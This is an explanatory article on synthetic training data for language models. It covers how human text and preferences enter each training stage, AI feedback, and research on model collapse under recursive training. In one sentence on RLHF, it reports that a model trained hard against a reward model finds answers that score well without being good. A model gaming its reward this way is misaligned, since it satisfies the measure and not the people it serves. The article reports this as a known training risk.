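# Whether AI-generated training data can do without human preferences and human-written text

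## What synthetic data, human text and human preferences each do in training

Synthetic data is training data generated wholly or partly by an AI model. It has become a standard part of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In early 2022, people still wrote almost all the web pages, books and example answers that taught these models to be useful, and made almost all the judgments about which of two answers was better. Models now write many of the examples and make many of the judgments, at a small fraction of the cost.

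Researchers disagree about how far AI-generated data can replace human text and preferences. Some expect models to deteriorate when they learn mainly from other models' text. Others expect them to stay capable but stop reflecting what people want. A third objection is that people may be entitled to a say in how AI systems behave, even if leaving them out causes no measurable loss in quality. How strong each objection is depends on what human text and preferences contribute at each stage of training.

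Two published training recipes, nearly four years apart, show how that contribution has changed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions using the work of hired people. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, down to the individual datasets. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose makers disclose little about their data, so it is a better guide to what developers can do than to what OpenAI or Anthropic do.

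### Predicting text

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the opening of a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the token that did come next more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. It has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

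Olmo 3's main run covered about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76 per cent of them, academic PDFs 14 per cent and computer code 7 per cent; mathematical pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias supplied the rest. People wrote most of this text for human readers. Models probably wrote some of it, since the web crawl ran to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, and model-written pages are not reliably marked. Ettinger and colleagues kept exercises and sample conversations out of this run, partly because there were too few of them to make a difference at that scale, even with models generating more.

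A shorter run of 100 billion tokens followed, and more than half of it, about 58 billion tokens, came from sources that the developers label synthetic. For one dataset, a model rewrote mathematical web pages. For another, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. The developers also generated 100 similar problems for each of 7,500 existing mathematics problems. Much synthetic text is thus based on human text, and "trained on synthetic data" can mean training on anything from lightly reworded text to text that a model made up entirely.

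### Imitating example answers

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses the same prediction method on a narrower set of text, made up of prompts (the instructions or questions a user might send) paired with good answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors had to write the earliest ones themselves because customers rarely sent plain instructions to models that could not yet follow them.

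The version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering learned from about 2.25 million examples at this stage, and other models wrote the reasoning and the answers. Some prompts still came from people, including about 76,000 from a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. In one of the programming datasets a model wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, wrote the tests that decided which solutions stayed in. Training a model on a stronger model's output goes by the name of distillation. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his online textbook on this kind of training, regards example answers as the part of the process where models have largely displaced human writers, the hardest reasoning problems excepted. (He also worked on Olmo 3.)

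### Learning from comparisons

Preference data records which of two or more outputs a judge prefers. It is easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's *Preference Data* gives this as a main reason developers collect these comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

No contractor can rank every answer that a model might give, so the developers train a second model to predict the rankings. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The usual way of connecting scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

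P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73 per cent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, because only the difference counts, as Lambert shows in *Reward Modeling*. A difference of 3 would raise A's probability to 95 per cent.

For each recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the judge picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. The program adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs.

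The language model then writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT was trained this way on about 31,000 prompts, with no human ratings of its answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the model that had imitated the contractors, because a reward model only approximates its judges' preferences, and a language model trained hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many developers now use a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more probable that answer has become since the stage began, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the scores.

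The formula doesn't depend on who the judge is, so a developer can replace the contractors with an AI judge, a language model that compares or scores outputs, and change nothing else. This is called AI feedback. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) built a complete pipeline of this kind in *Human or Synthetic?*. One model played the user, with a randomly drawn character description to vary the conversations, and also wrote two candidate replies. A second model compared the replies 32 times, in shuffled order so that it could not simply favour whichever came first, and the majority decided the label. They estimated the cost at one or two cents per pair, against $1.30 for a human comparison.

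Whether the judges are human or AI, the formula gives each answer only one score, so it cannot distinguish disagreement between judges from hesitation within a single judge. For example, it produces the same scores when 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A as when everybody leans mildly towards A and picks it 73 per cent of the time.

Olmo 3 shows that preference data can be made without a person or a model judging the answers. The developers took 200,000 prompts for their reasoning model, had a large model from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family write the "preferred" answers and a very small one from the same family write the "rejected" answers, and trained on the pairs. They assumed the large model's answer would usually be better and did not check this for any pair.

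### Learning from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running unit tests on code. The result serves as a verifiable reward, and reinforcement learning on it needs neither a human rater nor a reward model. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the method's name dates from an Allen Institute paper of November 2024, and the method became central to training two months later with R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying this kind of reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers.

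Such training needs problems worth solving and a check that accepts the right solutions. People used to supply both, but models can now write problems and some of the checks, such as GPT-4.1's tests. Where no firm check exists, developers use AI judges. Olmo 3's last training stage, for example, combined verifiable rewards with a judge's scores.

Several 2026 training recipes add another kind of model-generated signal. Developers train specialist models, for instance one for mathematics and one for programming, and then merge them into a single student model. The student writes its own answers, and at every token, training moves its probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist, which serves as its teacher. Lambert and Timbers count more than ten teachers in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

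### What people still supply when nobody labels anything

A developer can thus train an assistant without paying anyone to compare answers. People may still supply the text used to train the base model, write the prompts, principles and tests, and choose the goals.

Human-written text includes product reviews, arguments, advice columns and votes on comments, so a base model has been trained on an enormous number of human judgements before any preference training starts. An AI judge draws on those judgements whenever it picks the more helpful of two replies. Prompts also determine which subjects the model practises and what kind of help it learns to expect people to want. According to Lambert, developers' main other use of human data work is now for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

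Developers use principles to tell an AI judge what to look for. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model applies a list of rules that people wrote. Some developers let a model write a separate checklist for each prompt, though a person still drafts the instructions for writing checklists. Similarly, GPT-4.1 could write the tests for Olmo 3's coding problems, but people had decided that a good solution should pass tests.

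The choice of goals is the hardest of the five to see, because no dataset records it. Ettinger and colleagues kept the data sources that raised scores on abilities they had picked in advance, including mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. They removed example answers that mentioned other AI developers, and also reasoning that reflected what they call "Chinese political values". They chose among several finished versions of the model partly by asking each a series of informal questions, which they call "vibe tests", and considering their impressions of the answers. These choices reflect human preferences in the ordinary sense, those of a handful of people.

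So the phrase "no human preference data" can describe quite different situations.

| What the developer did | Where human judgement can still enter |
|---|---|
| Had an AI judge compare outputs | The judge's own training, which may have included human comparisons |
| Had an AI judge apply written principles | The principles, and the judge's training |
| Paired a strong model's answers with a weak model's | The strong model's training, and the benchmarks that earned it the name "strong" |
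| Used automatic checks only | The problems, the checks, the choice of subjects and the text behind the base model |

A model trained on another model's outputs can be indirectly shaped by human preferences. Olmo 3's "preferred" answers came from a Qwen model, so any human comparisons used to train that model may have influenced Olmo 3 too. Outsiders can seldom trace this influence. Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows what balance of human and AI preference data the latest models use. An experiment that removes human labels from one stage therefore tests only whether that stage needs new labels, not whether a model could have reached the same point if people had never supplied any.

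### Three claims about doing without people

The claim of decline holds that models get worse when each one learns from data that earlier models produced (a self-consuming loop), and that fresh human-written text prevents this. Researchers call the predicted outcome model collapse, in which rare content disappears first and then overall quality falls. Testing the claim requires running such a loop for several generations with different amounts of human text, and measuring each generation against human writing it has never seen. Rare material has to be measured separately, because an average can hold steady while unusual words, facts and styles disappear. The test also has to resemble practice, since a loop that discards all earlier data and keeps every output regardless of quality is harsher than developers' actual practice.

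Drift is a separate failure, in which a model moves away from what people want because no person corrects it any longer. This can happen even if the model writes fluently, solves hard problems and knows obscure facts. An obvious way to test for this is to train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with human comparisons and one with an AI judge's, and ask people which they prefer. It matters that people judge the result, because if an AI judge both labels the training data and marks the results, any preference it doesn't share with people will count as success. Banerjee and colleagues used one model to label and another to mark, and two of the researchers checked the marking by hand on 50 comparisons for each task. That is better than no check, but it would miss a fault that appears in one conversation in a thousand, or one that only people unlike the researchers would notice. Drift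 may also build up over repeated rounds of training, or appear only as people's own views change, and a single comparison between two finished models would catch neither.

The claim that people should have a say would stand even if an AI judge predicted every person's choice without error and synthetic text never deteriorated. People would not usually accept a perfectly accurate opinion poll as a substitute for an election, and someone may feel the same about the rules by which a widely used AI system answers questions on politics, religion or medicine. Benchmarks can't settle this because the dispute is over what people are owed, but some facts are relevant: whose preferences a dataset holds, who chose those people, and whether anyone outside the company can find out and object. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly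 their contractors and their own researchers. Human feedback as developers have practised it gave very few people a say, so a defender of the claim has to ask for more than a return to the methods of 2022.

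## What happens when a model is trained repeatedly on its own output

The claim of decline is the easiest of the three to test, because a researcher can train each model only on the previous model's output, which is the harshest form of the self-consuming loop, and examine the results.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) divides model collapse into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the content rare in the human data. In late collapse, its output hardly resembles the human data and usually varies far less.

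*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes model collapse from two better-known problems: catastrophic forgetting, where training on a new task overwrites an old one, and data poisoning, where an attacker plants harmful examples. Model collapse can happen without a new task or an attacker.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the decline to three kinds of error, and they consider the error from finite samples the main one. A generated dataset leaves some things out by chance, so the next model cannot learn them from it. An infinitely large dataset would remove this error.

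Limited model capacity causes a different error, which more data cannot fix. If the data have two peaks and the model can represent only one, it will put much of its probability in the gap between them, where data were sparse. On its own, this error is introduced only once, because the next generation learns from data with a single peak, which the model can represent accurately.

The remaining source of error is imperfect training, which may produce a worse model than the capacity allows, for instance because of biases in how the training procedure adjusts the parameters.

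These errors can amplify one another. A model that has fitted its data badly may assign a high probability to text no person would write. It then generates that text, and the next model learns it as if a person had written it. A model with more capacity can match the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit more of the random noise in a sample.

### A bell curve refitted a hundred times

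Suppose the human data follow a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do. The model is also a bell curve, defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Someone draws 100 values from the human data, fits the model to them, draws 100 new values from the fitted model, and repeats the process. A bell curve can represent this data exactly and the fitting is a simple calculation, so any decline must come from the limited size of the samples.

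The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the sample most probable. For the variance of n values, it gives:

estimated variance = (sum of squared distances from the sample's own mean) / n

The sample's own mean is closer to the sampled values than the true mean is, so the estimated variance is slightly low. On average it is (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 0.99 for 100 values. The next generation samples from this narrower curve and loses another 1 per cent on average. After 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, about 37 per cent of the original.

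Statisticians can correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the variance constant when averaged over many runs, but the variance of each run still shrinks towards zero if the run goes on long enough. Every generation multiplies the variance by a random factor close to 1, and a rise of 10 per cent followed by a fall of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original. A few runs with high variance keep the average up while the others shrink. For the same reason, the average of 37 per cent for the uncorrected method overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, since the median is only about 13 per cent.

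The mean of the distribution drifts too. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) plotted 25 runs with 100 samples per generation. The spread tended to zero in every run, but the means settled at different values. They also proved that the number of generations needed for collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so a loop that would collapse over hundreds of generations with 100 samples would take millions with a million samples.

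### A phrase that drops out

Rare content can disappear much sooner. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 0.001 and each generation produces 1,000 phrases. The phrase should appear once on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, about 0.37. If it doesn't, a model that copies the sample's frequencies will give it a probability of zero, so no later generation can produce it. "Once you don't sample, then they disappear," Yarin Gal, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, told Communications of the ACM.

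The phrase may also become more common by chance. If it turns up three times in the sample, its probability triples in the next generation. A later sample can reverse that gain, but if the phrase's probability falls to zero, it stays at zero for as long as the loop continues. Shumailov and colleagues show that a model that copies frequencies must eventually repeat a single output for ever. The probability that a given phrase will be that output equals its original frequency.

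How long a phrase lasts depends mostly on how many times it occurred in the original data. Suresh and colleagues derived a formula that, for rare phrases in a large dataset, comes to:

chance of surviving k generations ≈ 1 − e^(−c × g(k))

Here c is the number of original occurrences, g(1) is 1, and each later g is 1 − e^(−previous g). The formula gives these chances:

| Occurrences in the original data | Still present after 10 generations | Still present after 100 generations |
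|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 86% |

A very large corpus thus protects common phrases for a long time, but it does little for the many phrases that occur in it only once or twice.

Real language models do more than copy frequencies. They give some probability to phrases that were not in their training data, so a lost phrase could return. For the same reason, they can introduce phrases that were never in the human data, and later models trained on their output then learn those as well.

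### Early experiments on text and images

Shumailov and colleagues ran the loop on OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters. The model had already learned from a large body of human text, and they fine-tuned it, or continued its training, on a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They continued to the ninth generation and repeated each experiment five times.

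Each generation was tested for perplexity on the original Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. With no original data kept in training, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random 10 per cent of the original data was mixed into each generation's training, performance declined only slightly. That variant also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping original data.

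A perplexity of 28 is still far better than the 115 that OPT-125M scored before any fine-tuning. The paper also gives 34 for the model fine-tuned on real text, and its main text does not reconcile this with the starting figure of 20. The samples are much worse than the scores suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about church architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A model can be tolerably good at predicting a human writer's next word and still fail at composing a passage.

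Shumailov and colleagues also used the original model to score the text its successors generated. Later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but they also accumulated errors, producing some text that the original would almost never have generated. Repetition was not the cause, because penalising it made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

Two features of the design complicate the result. Every generated passage continued a human one, so human text still influenced each round. But the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so discards rare ones even when the model could have produced them. Xie and Hu list settings that favour probable text among the factors that speed up collapse. In Suresh and colleagues' calculations, sampling alone erodes a large dataset slowly, so beam search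 and imperfect training probably caused much of the damage here.

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, first circulated in 2023, tested image models and trained each generation from scratch. They used StyleGAN2 to generate faces and a small diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image step by step, to generate handwritten digits. They measured the realism of the generated images separately from how much of the real images' variety was covered.

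When sampling did not favour better-looking images, both quality and variety fell. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces became more visible with each generation, and by the tenth the digits were illegible. People usually adjust image models to produce cleaner, more typical images, which reduces variety. With that adjustment, quality held up but variety fell faster. The digits stayed legible, but each numeral converged towards a single version, a problem that inspecting a few images would not have revealed.

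Both papers are early work on small models. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the results would also hold for larger models trained from scratch, but they did not test this because of the environmental impact.

### Developers do not train this way

The main objection is that no developer throws away all earlier data and trains on whatever the last model produced. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, did neither. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that machine-written text on the web adds to the human text instead of replacing it, which slows the decline. The proofs in the *Nature* paper cover only the case in which the newest model supplies all the data. Alemohammad and colleagues call the fully synthetic loop a worst case, and in their other experiments enough fresh real data prevented the decline.

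This objection defeats the prediction that chatbots will soon produce gibberish because the web is filling up with their output, but Gal does not make that prediction. He told the magazine that collapse was an important consideration but not the imminent disaster that some news coverage had suggested. He also pointed out that collapse requires repeated steps, each depending on the last. A hospital that adds synthetic images of a rare cancer to its training data only once does not meet that condition.

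The experiments do show that a closed loop cannot be relied on to restore what it has lost. Old human data helps because it brings back information that the newest model no longer has. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a follow-up by several of the researchers who ran the image experiments, distinguishes slowing the decline from preventing it. At that time, researchers had found no way to prevent it in a loop without outside knowledge, but fresh real data or an independent check on the generated examples could prevent it.

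Koyejo warned that synthetic data could also erase less represented groups of people through this loss of rare content. His colleague Diyi Yang said that very few researchers had studied this risk, partly because developers publish so little about how they train their large models.

### How fast, and under what conditions

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, analysed a more realistic case than the sealed loop, in which a fixed share, a, of each generation's data is fresh and real. They found that an error made m generations ago counts towards the current total with a weight of (1 − a)^(2m). With 10 per cent fresh data, an error keeps 81 per cent of its weight after one generation and about 12 per cent after ten. With 50 per cent fresh data, it keeps 25 per cent after one generation and about a millionth after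 ten.

Old errors fade, but each round of training adds new ones. If every generation adds some minimum error, the model never settles at the true distribution. If the new errors shrink quickly enough, the total stays bounded however long the loop runs. The theory assumes that each generation's error is already small, which may require an enormous number of samples for complex data. In a simulation with artificial data, the output had spread out badly after 20 generations with 10 per cent fresh data, but stayed stable with 90 per cent. The bell curve narrows instead of spreading, so a developer who checked only for shrinking variety would miss this problem.

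Counting rare examples can also mislead. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained models on small pictures of clothing, mixing fresh images with generated ones to which they had added noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. The noise had pushed other items just inside the bag category and moved real bags away from its centre. The added noise makes this a special case, but counting could hide the same kind of loss wherever it is the only way a group is tracked.

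Repeated training on generated data need not end in degradation. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* presents a mathematical model in which successive learners, each trained on generated data, can stabilise on a structured dataset. These networks are much simpler than language models, and a stable dataset does not necessarily preserve everything in the original.

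Developers also train on the output of other companies' models, as Olmo 3's developers did with models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such arrangements as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that learn from it. A stable source, which does not change from round to round, may be a stream of human data or a model trained once on human data and not updated since. They count a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data.

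In their example, one model avoids collapse even though it learns only from another model, which draws on two stable sources. A different model learns only from itself and collapses. A third learns partly from a stable source but also from the self-taught model, and it collapses too. Whether a model collapses therefore depends on whether it and every model upstream of it have a route back to a stable source. Wu and colleagues proved this for linear regression and a broader family of statistical models, assuming that all the models are meant to learn the same thing. They supported it with experiments on small image datasets. Applying their test to commercial language models would require knowing which models supplied each developer's data, which developers rarely disclose.

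## How much human-written text prevents the decline

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two policies for training successive models. Under replacement, as in a sealed loop, each model learns only from the previous model's output. Under accumulation, it learns from the original data plus everything earlier models generated. Neither policy adds new human data, so under accumulation the original data's share of the training set falls to half in the second generation and a tenth in the tenth.

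### Replacing old data or keeping it

The difference is easiest to calculate for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and learns the weights from examples. Each generation uses the same inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions plus random noise, and fits new weights. Let E be the error of the first model, which learned from real labels. (E equals σ²d / (T − d − 1) for d inputs, T examples per generation and noise of variance σ².) Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error:

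error after n generations = n × E

Under accumulation, the batch from generation i joins i − 1 earlier batches, so its noise affects only 1/i of the data. The error is a squared quantity, which shrinks that batch's contribution to 1/i²:

error after n generations = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, however many terms it has. After ten generations, the error is 10E under replacement and about 1.55E under accumulation. After a hundred, the errors are 100E and about 1.63E.

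Accumulation might help only because it produces a larger dataset. To check this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third policy, which discards the old data but generates enough new data to match the size of the accumulated dataset. Generation i then contributes E/i, which gives a sum of about 2.93E after ten generations. The sum grows very slowly but without limit. In this model, extra synthetic data therefore slows the decline, but stopping it requires keeping the old data.

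Small language models behaved similarly. The researchers trained each generation from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. A model with 9 million parameters began with a test loss of 1.82 (loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better). Under replacement, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth, raising perplexity from about 6 to 18. Under accumulation, the loss fell to 1.74 by the fourth generation, while the third policy gave 2.18. A model with about 125 million parameters started at 1.71 and reached 2.23 under replacement and 1.59 under accumulation.

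The improvement under accumulation doesn't prove that the models learned anything from the generated stories, because later generations also trained for more steps. A more basic limitation is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset, so the "real" data in this experiment was itself synthetic. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, but it cannot show that this data must be human-written.

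Accumulation worked less well for images. In a loop that generated faces, the error still rose, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories. The model could still reproduce glasses when it reconstructed a test photograph, so it had kept the ability to produce them even though it rarely did so in new faces.

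Alemohammad and colleagues concluded from experiments with faces that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the chart of those results and saw the error levelling off. They define collapse as error that keeps growing, so they don't count a model as collapsed if it is permanently worse but its error has stopped growing.

Whether accumulating data prevents the decline also depends on the type of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) constructed families of distributions for which the usual fitting method works well on real data, but has a substantial chance of failing after the addition of one equally large batch of generated data. They designed these families to make the method fail, so the result limits what can be proved in general but does not predict how language models will behave.

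### Why theorists disagree on the amount

Theoretical estimates of the human data required range from one example per generation to many human examples for every generated one. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four meanings of "model collapse" in the literature. Zhang and colleagues use another, in which a loop fails once the typical examples of a rare category drop below a set fraction of their original share.

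The lowest estimate comes from Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, a later version of which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. They studied exponential families, a class of simple distributions that includes the bell curve and the coin flip. Each model in their loop learns from many examples generated by its predecessor and a few from outside. They found that one outside example can be enough to prevent collapse, but the loop needs it in every generation, not just once.

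One outside example can make a difference even among a million generated ones, because random sampling error is also tiny at that scale. With M generated examples, the random change in the model from one generation to the next has a variance proportional to 1/M. The outside example pulls the model back by an amount that is also proportional to 1/M, so the two effects stay in balance over many generations, however large M is.

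Success here means that the model's parameters settle into a stable spread, which can be very wide, instead of getting stuck at an extreme. Suppose each generation estimates a fair coin's chance of heads from a huge number of generated flips and one real flip. By the paper's formula, the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent in the long run, so it is useless even though the loop has avoided collapse. With 100 real flips per generation, the typical error falls to about 3.5 percentage points.

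Building in a preference for moderate parameter values can prevent collapse in some of these models without any outside data. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed. In *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, Roudi told Live Science that the next step was to test larger and more complex models.

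Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, set a stricter standard, requiring the model to converge on the true distribution. Their model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. Each generation adds a batch of real and generated samples to a growing pool, and the fitting procedure cannot tell which are which. They proved that the model converges exactly when the following sum grows without limit:

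sum over all generations of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool)

If every batch is the same size, the batch in generation t makes up roughly 1/t of the pool. Any constant share of real data in each batch is enough for the expected squared error of the estimated mean to shrink towards zero, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln(t), which is about 11 per cent by generation 10,000, is enough, but a share of 1/√t, which is about 1 per cent by then, is not. If no real data arrives after the first batch, the error never disappears, but it never exceeds twice its starting value.

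Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: even 1 per cent synthetic data can cause collapse. They analysed a single round of linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples, where the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. Adding data reduces the ordinary sources of error, but one term remains. For very large datasets it is approximately:

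remaining error ≈ (synthetic share)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels is from the real one. Collapse here means that the mismatch keeps the error above some minimum, so larger datasets eventually stop helping. This minimum may be very low. With 10 per cent synthetic data it is a hundredth of its value with synthetic data alone, and with 1 per cent it is a ten-thousandth.

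The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the generator. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a fixed mismatch between synthetic and real data, so extra synthetic data repeats the same mistake. Turgeman and Tirer refit the generator in every round, and its mistakes shrink as real data comes in. The fixed mismatch fits better when a developer trains on the output of another company's finished model, and the refitted generator fits better when a developer keeps retraining a model on a mixture of its own output and new human text.

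Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate in *Preventing Model Collapse*. Their model chooses among n possible outputs, and its training data accumulates with a constant ratio of human to generated examples. They allow for imperfect training and for temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors likely outputs when it generates text. They count training as successful if the model ends up close to a stable compromise between the human distribution and its own output, even if that compromise differs from the human distribution.

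An earlier analysis of the same loop measured closeness with straight-line distance, which is misleading when there are many outputs. For example, two distributions spread evenly over separate halves of 10,000 outputs have nothing in common, yet they are only 0.02 apart. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance, which always places such a pair at the maximum of π/2. To keep the guaranteed error shrinking in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of outputs, the earlier analysis implied a human-to-synthetic ratio that grows in proportion to n, whereas theirs implies one that grows slightly faster than n^(5/2). With ten times as many outputs, the ratio would therefore have to be more than 300 times as large, instead of ten times.

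These ratios guarantee stability, but the proof does not show that lower ratios would fail. For a fair coin with error-free training and ordinary sampling, the theorem guarantees stability only with more than eight human flips for every generated one. Yet the equation behind the theorem leads to the correct 50 per cent here with any positive share of human data. The paper gives a good reason to distrust the earlier guarantee, but it doesn't show that language models need more human text than synthetic text.

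### Mixtures tested on language models

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) directly tested mixtures of human and synthetic text. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, ranging from 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens of text. The human text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rephrasing some web pages in the style of Wikipedia, turning others into questions and answers, and writing new textbook chapters from keywords found in web pages.

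Each kind of synthetic text made up none, a third, two thirds or all of the training data. The researchers then measured how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and 14 other collections.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No clear gain, and a projected loss for larger models |
| Two thirds rephrased | Better, but slightly worse than one third for larger models |
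| One third rephrased | Same loss reached 5 to 10 times faster with large amounts of data |
| All textbook-style | Clearly worse |
| Two thirds textbook-style | Worse |
| One third textbook-style | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30 per cent, though it varied with model size and the amount of data. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably produce better training text. For some of the comparisons, the researchers fitted curves to runs of up to 100 billion tokens and extended them to 8 trillion, and projected from models of up to 3 billion parameters to models of 400 billion. The curves' predictions were within half a per cent of the results of the largest actual runs, but those runs were far smaller than the largest projected ones.

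Kang and colleagues describe their results as mixed evidence on model collapse. They saw no decline from rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text followed the pattern that theories of collapse predict. They studied only one generation of training, so the results don't directly measure what would happen if the resulting models wrote the next dataset.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of synthetic fine-tuning data on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Examples written by the models made up between 0 and 50 per cent of the data and covered five tasks, including school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Scores stayed within 3 per cent of the baseline with up to 20 per cent synthetic data. Above 30 per cent, they fell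 by 8 to 15 per cent, even in the larger models, and the largest drop was in mathematics.

This is weak evidence for a general limit of 20 per cent. The researchers deliberately kept every generated example, including wrong answers that developers would normally try to remove. Raising the synthetic share also lowered the real share, so some of the damage may come from having fewer real examples. The paper wrongly describes the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of image generation, although they included a language model. It also reports that the models' confidence became unreliable two or three generations before their accuracy dropped, but no experiment lasted more than three generations.

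Olmo 3's developers far exceeded this supposed limit when they fine-tuned its reasoning model, but they used answers from capable models and filtered many of them. The percentage of AI-generated text is therefore a poor guide on its own, since the same percentage can contain checked solutions from a strong model or unchecked mistakes from a weak one.

The two studies also appear to disagree about how model size affects tolerance for synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated it less well, while Du and colleagues found that a model with 12 billion parameters could tolerate about twice as much as one with 410 million. The source of the data may explain this. Kang and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter generator for models of every size in their main experiments, and larger models probably have less to learn from a fixed generator. In Du and colleagues'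 study, the models being tested wrote the examples, so a larger model could learn from better ones. The regression theory of Dohmatob and colleagues is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding. It predicts that a large mismatch between synthetic and real data harms larger models more, although the trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

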